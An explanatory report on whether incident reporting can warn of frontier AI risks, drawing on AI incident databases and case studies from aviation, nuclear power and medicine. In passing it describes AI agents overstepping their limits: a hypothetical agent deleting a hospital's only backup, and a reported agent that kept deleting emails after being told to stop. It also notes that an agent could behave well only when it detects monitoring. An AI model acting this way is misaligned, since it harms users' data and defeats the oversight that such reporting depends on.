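# Can incident reporting catch frontier AI risks before they cause serious harm?

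## What is an AI incident report, and what would count as early warning?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, sent to a body with responsibility for such systems. Developers, users, victims and outside researchers can file reports. The reports can go to regulators, other government agencies, developers or the editors of public databases. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine American industries with well-established reporting, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams. Incident reporting for AI is only beginning. When they wrote, in July 2025, only China and the European Union required it for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed reporting laws.

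One argument for incident reporting is that it can catch failures that testing misses. Before release, developers put a model through evaluations (set tasks that measure what it can do) and red-teaming (attempts by testers to make it misbehave). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, whereas real use brings attacks, applications and model behaviour that nobody planned for. A customer who finds that an AI system has emptied the wrong account can report what happened without knowing in advance how such systems fail.

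Unforeseen failures are most worrying in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, while *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes the danger in its definition: highly capable models that "could pose severe risks to public safety". Some of those risks come from the system itself. An AI agent takes actions on its own, such as running code, sending messages or moving files, and a misaligned agent pursues a goal in ways its developer or user did not intend. Other risks come from misuse, a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as working towards a biological weapon or running a disinformation campaign. The distinction affects who can report. A company whose agent misbehaves may find the evidence in its own records, but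 misuse is harder for a developer to detect because the person responsible has every reason to make their requests look ordinary and does much of the work where the developer cannot see it.

### What counts as an incident

In common usage, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A precursor is an event or condition that comes before a more serious accident and shares a cause with it. A near miss with a freak cause may not be a precursor, because a more serious accident with the same cause may never follow.

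People who collect AI incidents disagree about whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors compile from published accounts, includes them. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, excludes near misses. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as hazards, which are events that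 "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group asks an AI agent to free up server space, and the agent starts deleting the only backup of the patients' records. A technician at the hosting company happens to see the traffic and cuts the connection before any irreplaceable data is lost. The AI Incident Database would count this as an incident because the agent set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and an outside intervention stopped it. The OECD would classify it as a hazard because nobody was harmed. A reporting duty that covered only incidents as the OECD defines them would therefore not require the hospital group to report it.

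Suppose that the agent's own deletion limit had stopped it. Atherton and McGregor would usually not count that as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD's wording has no such exception, so the event could still be a hazard. Or suppose that the agent had deleted a dummy backup during a trial at the developer's offices. The database's editors presume that failures which stay inside testing and have no consequences are not incidents. That rule is sensible for an archive of harm but awkward for early warning about frontier models, because a new model's behaviour often first shows in the developer's own tests and internal use. The presumption may not hold when a real outside target is involved. A failed attack can qualify if harm was credible and something independent prevented it.

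Wei and Heim offer a finer scale, which runs from a condition to an event. In their terms, the hospital agent's permission to delete files without asking anyone is a hazard, a narrower use of the word than the OECD's. The hazard becomes a "situation" when the hospital connects the agent to live servers. The technician's lucky intervention makes the event a near miss, but it would have been a harm event if records had been lost. Their working definition of an incident includes both near misses and harm events. This makes it more useful for early warning, because a system that records only harm events misses the chance to learn from near misses first.

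### From the event to the action

Six steps must all happen in order before a report can prevent anything. In the hospital's case, they would be as follows.

1. The event happens: the agent starts deleting the backup.
2. Someone notices: the technician sees unusual traffic.
3. Someone recognises what it means. The technician could easily log a software fault and go home. Recognition here means seeing that the agent treated the backup as waste because that served the goal it had.
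4. Someone reports it, to the agent's developer or to an authority.
5. Someone analyses the report, looks for similar cases among other customers and works out the cause.
6. Someone acts: the developer withdraws the permission or changes the model, and other hospitals get a warning.

The losses along such a chain add up quickly. If each of the five steps after the event succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the warning gets through 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the warning gets through 33 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because in practice the steps do not fail independently and a recurring fault gives people several chances to catch it.

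People often use "incident reporting" to cover three different activities. The first, monitoring, is the collection and checking of records of what an AI system does. It helps people notice problems and preserves the evidence they later need to work out the cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe developers monitoring in three layers. Fast automated filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower and more thorough checks go over whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for what both missed. Like tests before release, the filters are limited because somebody has to decide what they look for. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Those incidents were production faults of all kinds rather than the dangers of frontier models, but the share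 is large enough to suggest that automated monitoring alone would miss a good deal. Monitoring also produces false alarms that staff have to sort from the real ones, and the more a company monitors, the more alerts they face.

Reporting moves information from those who have it to those who can use it. Kolt and colleagues stress that the organisations that develop and deploy frontier models hold much of the relevant information, while governments hold little. Other parties hold some of it too. A cloud provider, a company that builds a product on someone else's model and a member of the public may each see part of the same event without any of them seeing enough to recognise it.

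Response is what the recipient or the developer does after a report. Wei and Heim list four things a recipient can do: share the information with others in the industry, disclose it to the public, audit the company, or take regulatory action. The developer can also act, most quickly by suspending the system. None of the three activities can replace another. A strict duty to report does not help with events that a company never looked for, and an agency cannot act on excellent reports if it has no staff to read them.

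### What makes a warning early

A warning is early if the chain finishes before serious harm occurs. Serious harm here means any of the harms in Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious AI incident: a death or serious injury to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

Two of the delays in the chain have names. The discovery delay runs from the event to the moment the responsible company learns of it. The notification delay runs from discovery to the moment the company tells the affected party or the authority, and it includes the time people need to recognise what they have found. Analysis and action take further time. If the lead time is the interval between the first, minor event and the serious harm, the condition is:

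discovery delay + notification delay + time to analyse + time to act < lead time

Suppose the same fault would destroy a second hospital's records thirty days after the near miss at the first. The first hospital learns of its near miss after one day and takes fifteen more to report it. The developer then needs ten days to find the cause and seven to change the agent. That makes 33 days, so the warning comes three days too late, although everyone did their part. If the notification delay were two days, the total would be 20 days, which is early enough. But if the hospital had needed forty days to discover what happened, no reporting deadline could have helped, because a deadline shortens only the notification delay.

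The condition is hard to apply. Nobody knows the lead time in advance, and when a warning works, the serious harm never happens, so there is no date to measure against and often no proof that anything was averted. Some harms also have no clear date. Perset and Aranda allow for smaller incidents that accumulate into a serious one, as might happen in a long disinformation campaign, and people can disagree about when such harm became serious. Still, the condition separates two things that the word "reporting" tends to blur, early warning of a disaster and a report that arrives afterwards and may well prevent the next one.

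### What the public databases can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from a few public collections, which have grown fast. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports over 750 incidents in that database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries in three months, with the database's numbering reaching 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The highest number is not an exact count of incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is about ten times larger, with some 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

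The gap in size reflects method more than thoroughness. Editors at the AI Incident Database check each submission and write each entry, while the monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. The same page gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. Because hazards count, the bar for inclusion can be low. One entry from September 2026 concerns a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security. The database's editors would call such a warning an issue at most, since nothing had yet happened to anyone.

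Two other collections add limited independent evidence. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's entries under several schemes with the help of language models, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The tracker is useful for sorting incidents, but an event that appears in both collections still has only one source. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes potential harm but requires an event that "becomes public".

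In practice, all of these databases require a public source. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, though the organisation is working on a way for people to submit incidents directly. The AI Incident Database also accepts court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, but these must be public too. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented, and that an absence of records doesn't show that no incidents occurred. The problem is worst for near misses. After a death or a fraud, someone may complain, but an agent that a colleague stopped in time leaves little more than a log entry. Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the existing databases did not track near misses at all. The AI Incident Database's definition includes them, but its editors can't record events that nobody has published. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still found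 no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

The databases are also slow by the standard of early warning. Atherton's list of entries for May to July 2026 includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta even though she had told it to stop. This happened on 23 February, more than two months before it was entered. Other entries in the same batch cover events from years earlier. The totals don't measure how often things go wrong, either. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Atherton says one cluster of entries from Kosovo resulted from his own decision to go back through the local press there.

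With that caution, the batch gives a rough idea of which dangers reach the news. Atherton sorts 25 of the 148 entries under political influence operations and 11 under agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. None of his ten groups is about biological weapons. Journalists can find a fake election video because it has to reach the public to work. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen needs no audience, so a database can record the request only if the developer or the police disclose it. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine industries they studied had built reporting systems beyond independent databases of this kind.

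## When can small failures warn of a large one?

Industries that collect near misses do so largely because of an argument that is almost a century old. Small failures often have the same causes as disasters but are far more common, so studying them gives people many chances to find and remove a cause before it produces a disaster. In the hospital example, an agent that mistook one customer's backup for waste would probably make the same mistake elsewhere. Most of those mistakes would do no harm, because another copy would exist or somebody would step in, but each would expose the fault that might destroy a hospital's only records.

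Frequent small failures can warn of a large one only if they share a cause with it. For example, a developer could receive a thousand reports of an agent misspelling file names and learn nothing about why it deletes backups.

### Heinrich's ratio

H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mainly in the insurance industry, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of every 330 industrial accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. The ratio became famous as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also claimed that the main causes of no-injury accidents are, "in average cases, identical with" those of major injuries (quoted in Wright, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, 2002).

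The evidence for Heinrich's claim was thin. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) compared four editions of Heinrich's book and found that the claim changed without any sign of new data. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were similar, and in the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. Nobody has found the original records, and Manuele doubts that the data ever existed. Dan Petersen, a co-author of the fifth edition, said he and his colleague had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich eventually gave his source as a study of over 5,000 cases. By his own ratio, more than 4,500 of them would have been accidents without injury, which companies rarely record.

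Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as a "major injury", but many people who cite his ratio take the term to mean a death or something close to it. Even if his figures were right, they would not show how many near misses come before a disaster. One ratio also could not hold for every hazard. Manuele gives the example of a building worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would put the worker's chance of escaping unhurt at ten in eleven, which is far too high for a fall from that height.

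Manuele's more important criticism is that many serious injuries, in his experience, are "singular and unique events" with several interacting causes, and that records of past incidents rarely contain anything like them. By its 1980 edition, Heinrich's own book made a similar point. According to figures Wright quotes from it, electricity accounted for 13 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. A firm that focused on its most common injuries would therefore work on lifting and neglect electrical hazards.

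### What later studies found

Wright thinks that both Heinrich and his critics confused how often accidents happen at each level of severity with why they happen. A ratio measures only frequency, so she compared causes directly in 240 incidents from one British railway company, some of which had led to death or injury, some to damage and some to nothing. Of the 21 causal factors on her list, only three differed significantly between the levels of severity: errors of knowledge, training and procedures. She called this "qualified support" for the idea that incidents of different severity have common causes. But a study of 240 incidents split three ways could easily miss a moderate difference.

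Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, ran a similar test on Dutch railways, using cases in which a train passed a signal at danger (a SPAD). They found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Shared causes are plausible here, since whether a train that runs a red signal hits anything depends a good deal on what happens to be on the line.

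Other researchers have looked at whether small events predict large ones, whatever their causes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each additional reportable event without an injury was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of a death at the same mine the following year. Part of this association was due to mine size, because mines with more workers have more events of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and other injuries, the figure fell to 2 per cent but remained statistically significant.

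More surprisingly, they found no significant association between ordinary injuries and later deaths after making the same allowances, whether or not the injured person lost days of work. So events that injured nobody were a better warning of deaths than minor injuries were. The likely reason is that the events American mines have to report even when nobody is injured include unplanned roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, and fires that burn for more than half an hour, any of which could have killed people. An accident that sprains someone's wrist is usually not that dangerous. Manuele makes the same exception when he says that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as powered vehicles or live electrical equipment.

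The strongest evidence on the other side is *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020), which analysed about fifteen years of monthly records from ten construction companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the standard American measure of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid. The researchers found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, and concluded that deaths "occur for different reasons". Their data do not establish this, because by their own analysis 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in TRIR is random, and a rate that noisy would hardly track deaths even if the causes were identical. The study is a good reason not to judge a company by its overall injury rate, but TRIR leaves out near misses, so the study did not test whether reports of dangerous ones give warning.

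These findings are compatible if a small failure's value as a warning depends on what it could have led to. For an AI developer, the total number of complaints about a model would then be like the construction companies' injury rate. An agent gaining control of a system it wasn't authorized to use would be more like a roof fall, even if it caused no harm.

### A race between warning and harm

Even a true precursor is useful only if people catch it and act before the serious harm occurs. A simple model shows how the odds depend on four quantities:

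- **p** is the average number of precursors a year.
- **q** is the fraction of precursors that people notice, report and act on.
- **c** is the average number of serious harms a year for as long as nobody removes the cause.
- **L** is the time in years from a caught precursor to a working remedy.

The fraction q counts only events that lead to action, so a report that nobody acts on does not raise it. If each of the five steps after the event succeeded 63 per cent of the time, q would be about 0.1. Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft.

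For a warning to work, a caught precursor must first arrive before the serious harm does. Caught precursors arrive at a rate of qp a year and serious harms at a rate of c, so the chance that a caught precursor comes first is qp/(qp + c). The harm must then hold off for another L years while people prepare the remedy. If the rate of harm is constant, the chance of that is exp(−cL), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −cL. Multiplying the two gives:

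chance that action comes first = qp/(qp + c) × exp(−cL)

A fault might produce 20 precursors a year, of which people catch one in ten. Left alone, it would cause serious harm once a decade on average, and a remedy takes six months. So p = 20, q = 0.1, c = 0.1 and L = 0.5. People catch two precursors a year, so the chance that they catch one before serious harm occurs is 2/2.1, or about 95 per cent. The chance that no serious harm occurs during the six months the remedy takes is exp(−0.05), also about 95 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 91 per cent that the remedy comes before serious harm, even though people miss nine in ten precursors.

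If a danger instead has one precursor a year, people catch one in twenty, and c and L stay the same, the first caught precursor takes 20 years to arrive on average, while the harm takes ten. The first part falls to 0.05/0.15, or 33 per cent, and the overall chance falls to about 32 per cent. The figures in both cases are meant to show which improvements would help, not to estimate any real danger.

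| | Frequent precursors (p = 20) | Rare precursors (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 91% | 32% |
| Remedy takes three months instead of six | 93% | 33% |
| People catch twice as many precursors | 93% | 48% |
| People catch every precursor | 95% | 86% |

When precursors are rare, better detection helps a great deal, but a faster remedy makes little difference because there is usually no warning to act on.

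### How the assumptions can fail

The formula holds only if precursors and harms occur at constant rates, each event is independent of the others, and the remedy works. Hallowell and colleagues make the first two assumptions about injuries per hour of work. They accept that some hours are more dangerous than others but argue that the differences even out over a long enough period. Developers of frontier models don't have long periods to average over, because they keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

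Rising capabilities increase c, the rate of serious harm. If the fault in the first case caused serious harm once a year instead of once a decade, and nothing else changed, the chance of acting before the harm occurs would drop from 91 to 40 per cent. More capable systems might well produce more precursors too, but even ten times as many would raise the chance only to 58 per cent, because the remedy takes six months and the harm comes about once a year. A new model may also fail in ways that its predecessor did not, and reports about the old model would not describe those faults.

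Independence can fail without anyone realising it. A q of 0.1 might mean that each precursor has a one in ten chance of being caught, so that twenty precursors give twenty chances. It might also mean a one in ten chance that the developer's monitoring can detect this kind of event at all, in which case, if it can't, all twenty will be missed. The average chance of catching a precursor is the same under both readings, but the chance that action comes before the large failure falls from 91 per cent under the first to about 9 per cent under the second.

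Deliberate attacks pose another problem for the model, because the first attempt may succeed. The second case allows ten precursors for every serious harm, which is generous if the precursors are failed attempts by someone competent. Suppose failures are only as common as successes, with p and c both at 0.1. Catching one failure in twenty then gives a less than 5 per cent chance of a warning before the serious harm. Catching every failure raises that chance to 48 per cent, so even perfect reporting would come too late more often than not.

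An adversary can also lower q on purpose. People who learn which requests attract attention will stop making them or spread them over several accounts and models. The attempts that get caught will tend to be the careless ones, so anyone who judges the danger by those reports will underestimate careful adversaries.

The last assumption is that the remedy removes the cause. Manuele quotes the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* on how often this goes wrong. Investigators find the technical flaw and the person who made the last error, and the organisation fixes the flaw and retrains or replaces the person. It then makes a further mistake, "the belief that the problem is solved". If the remedy in the first case has an even chance of failing and everybody stops looking once it is in place, the 91 per cent falls to 45 per cent. If people keep looking, and each caught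 precursor gives them another even chance of finding the right remedy, it falls only to 86 per cent.

A fix can make matters worse if it removes the warning but leaves the danger. For example, the developer of the hospital agent might train it never to delete a file with "backup" in its name. Reports would fall and the problem would seem solved, but the agent would still treat any file it didn't recognise as waste.

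### Repeated accidents and rare deliberate acts

Most of these failures stem from a difference between accidents that repeat and deliberate acts that are rare. Unlike a faulty valve, a person who intends harm may try to avoid detection and may look for another method when one is blocked. Such a person also learns from failure, so a failed attempt that warns the defenders may also make the next one better. Heinrich and his critics were arguing about accidents. Wei and Heim list catastrophic misuse among the harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate.

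Of the three dangers, misaligned agents fit the favourable case best. Many customers use the same model, so a fault is likely to show up repeatedly, and the developer may hold records of what happened. This holds only while the agent isn't concealing what it does. An agent that behaved well whenever it detected monitoring would have a low q for the same reason that a careful criminal would.

Biological weapons are an unfavourable case for incident reporting, because few people are likely to try to build one, those who do have every reason to hide it, and a single success could be a catastrophe. Reports may still help, because they can reveal weak safeguards as well as dangerous people. If many amateurs get past the same safeguard, even once each, the developer can learn of the repeated failures and repair it before someone competent tries.

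Disinformation falls between the two. A campaign has to publish a lot to have any effect, so there are many chances to notice it. But its operators hide who they are and can start again under new names after they are exposed, so a lasting remedy is hard to find.

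## How well has reporting worked in aviation, nuclear power and medicine?

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected incident reports for decades, with both successes and disasters to learn from. Before several of the disasters, someone had already seen the fault and written it down, but the warning failed at a later step.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Washington's Dulles Airport. The controller cleared the crew for their approach when they were 44 miles away, and they took this to mean that they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. According to *Boeing 727-231*, the Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the minimum altitude for that part of the route was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on his chart during the descent, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The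 aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. They realised what had happened only after landing. They told United's new internal reporting programme, and the company warned all its pilots. But as NASA's *ASRS* explains, there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

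The official accident report, in a copy published by the FAA (2022), describes an older warning that is missing from the usual account, which blames a failure to share information. On 1 July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA about approach clearances that gave no altitude and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study. That December it sent controllers a cautionary notice, which it cancelled the following June. It had planned to move the instructions into the controllers' handbooks. The US Air Force had raised a similar question in 1967 and was still corresponding with the FAA about it ten days after the crash.

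The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing factor. The FAA had already had more than four years to do so, while a system for sharing reports of United's near miss would have had six weeks to warn TWA's pilots.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA started a national reporting programme in May 1975 but soon realised that pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It asked NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

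According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots and others who break a rule by accident are protected from FAA fines and licence suspensions if they report it to NASA within ten days, though the FAA may still find a violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. NASA's analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter and eventually destroy the original report.

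Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it. In 2023, for example, they passed on a concern about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to paint a larger warning cross and move it nearer the runway.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and has taken in over 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected to process about 126,000 ASRS reports a year at a contract cost of about $3 million, or $24 a report, which is cheap by aviation standards. About 107,000 of those reports would come from airlines forwarding their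 own employees' reports, the connection that was missing in 1974.

NASA calls the number of crashes that incident reporting has prevented "unknowable". The number of reports doesn't measure danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Flying has also become safer for other reasons. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The FAA credits that device and its successor with helping to reduce such crashes from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

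ASRS shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the recipient and have some protection. NASA expects it would lose a significant amount of safety data without the protections. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages reporting. For AI, they suggest building separate systems for the two purposes.

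### Eighty close calls over Washington

ASRS has no authority to correct problems itself, so it depends on others to act on its alerts. That arrangement failed badly on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard.

Before the midair collision near Washington, D.C., the FAA had collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft in recent years. Controllers at the airport had also complained repeatedly that a helicopter route ran too close to the approach to one runway. "The data was in their own systems," said Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, in KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but Homendy said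 it produced no evidence that it had done so recently.

The NTSB included the failure to review the available data in the probable cause, according to CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026). Officials announced changes to the helicopter routes within weeks of the crash. They could have made those changes before the crash if someone had been responsible for reading the reports together and had the authority to move the route. Reading them together matters because a single close call can look like a pilot's mistake, while eighty in the same airspace suggest a problem with the airspace.

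### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a harder case, because the first was a clear warning. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

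The Lion Air crash also followed a near miss the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them switch off the motor that MCAS was using, and they landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but not the repeated nose-down movements or how the crew had stopped them. Engineers worked on the instruments and returned the aircraft to service. The captain had never heard of MCAS, so he could hardly have named it, but a full description of what the aircraft did might have kept it on the ground.

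After the crash, the authorities learned about MCAS quickly. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every two or three years. A committee of the US House of Representatives later disclosed the estimate. Boeing was already working on new software, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The second crash came about three months after the estimate and 132 days after the first. The Ethiopian crew began the emergency procedure but did not regain control.

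Pilots were using ASRS during those months, and in November 2018 one American captain filed a report complaining about how little information the manual gave pilots on the aircraft's systems. More reports like that would probably have made little difference, because the FAA already knew about the fault. Rather than ground the fleet until the software was ready, it chose a remedy that relied on pilots responding correctly within moments. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash.

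### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power had a near miss similar to United's. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading gauge reading convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes, they realised the valve was open, and they stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and its core was unharmed.

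Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, saw that the event could have been much worse. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly proposed that the company tell its customers not to cut back emergency cooling too soon. Bert Dunn repeated the advice more forcefully in February 1978, warning that the same event at higher power could well have damaged the core. Colleagues in another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem. Nobody settled the question, and the company did not send the instructions to its customers.

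On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, this time at 97 per cent power. The operators misread the situation in the same way and cut back the cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced what had happened to the engineers' memos and made this a central part of its findings.

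There were 18 months in which to pass on the warning, and two people had understood it and written down the right remedy. But nobody was required to decide on it by a set date, so a disagreement between two departments was enough to stop it. Later in 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which, among other things, passes the lessons of events at one plant to all the others.

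### Turning an event into a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. American nuclear plants must report many kinds of fault, most of them far less serious than the fault at Davis-Besse, and the programme's analysts work out how close each significant event came to damaging a reactor core.

Analysts start with a model of the nuclear plant that shows which combinations of safety systems would have to fail for the core to overheat. Each failure in the model has a probability based on operating experience. To assess a real event, the analysts set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1 and leave the others at their usual values or adjust them to the circumstances. They then calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too, which is the conditional probability of core damage.

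Take an invented example. A storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is in pieces for repair. Both of those failures now have a probability of 1. Suppose that the second generator fails to start one time in 20 and that, if it does fail, the staff have a one in 50 chance of not restoring power in time:

1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The event therefore had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, even though the second generator started and no damage occurred. A real model has many such paths, and analysts combine the probabilities of all those that end in core damage.

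Analysts use a second calculation for faults that go undiscovered for a time but cause no event. Suppose a broken pump raises the expected rate of core damage from 1 to 6 in 100,000 a year, and staff find it after 73 days, or 0.2 years. Multiplying the increase in the rate by the time gives the added probability of core damage, 0.00005 × 0.2, or one in 100,000. The NRC generally counts an event or fault as a precursor if its calculated probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Analysts later estimated the probability of core damage in the 1977 Davis-Besse event at about 7 in 100.

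This method weighs each event by what it could have led to, instead of applying a fixed ratio such as Heinrich's. But the programme can score only problems that somebody finds. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Deposits from the leak had been visible for years, but the plant's managers had treated them as a cleaning problem. The NRC eventually scored the damage at about 6 in 1,000.

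### RotaShield and Vioxx

In medicine, a reported illness would often have happened anyway. RotaShield, a vaccine against a severe form of infant diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in late 1998. By early July 1999, doctors and others had sent the national reporting system for vaccines 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. On 16 July, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors suspend use of RotaShield. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

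Fifteen was not an alarming number in itself. About 51 in every 100,000 American infants had intussusception each year before the vaccine existed, and infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was therefore:

1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15

By July 1999, the CDC had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. Twelve of the cases had begun within a week of a dose, no more than chance would produce. But the CDC knew that doctors report only a fraction of cases, and 13 of the 15 had followed the first of the three doses, which chance would not explain. Trials before approval had also found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among some 4,600 others, too few to establish a link. The CDC recommended suspending vaccination while it investigated.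 Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at about one in 10,000 infants.

Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, was sold from May 1999 to September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among older people with arthritis whether or not they take it. In the trial that led Merck, its manufacturer, to withdraw it, patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, while those on a placebo had 0.78.

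A doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would see about three of these events in four years, instead of the usual one or two. No doctor could tell which of them the drug had caused, and few would have thought to report any. An earlier trial had found about four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that this was because naproxen protected the heart. Only a comparison with patients taking neither drug settled whether Merck was right. By then, some 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx.

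Voluntary reports helped detect the harm from the RotaShield vaccine because the injury was rare, distinctive and appeared soon after the dose. They did little to reveal the harm from the painkiller Vioxx because the heart attacks it caused looked like ordinary illness. Even millions more reports of heart attacks would not have helped much without a comparison group of similar people who weren't taking the drug.

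### How much of this carries over to AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a similar reporting system for AI because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It expected that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems the system uncovered. This is a reasonable argument for starting to collect reports, but the successes in other industries relied on several advantages that AI mostly lacks.

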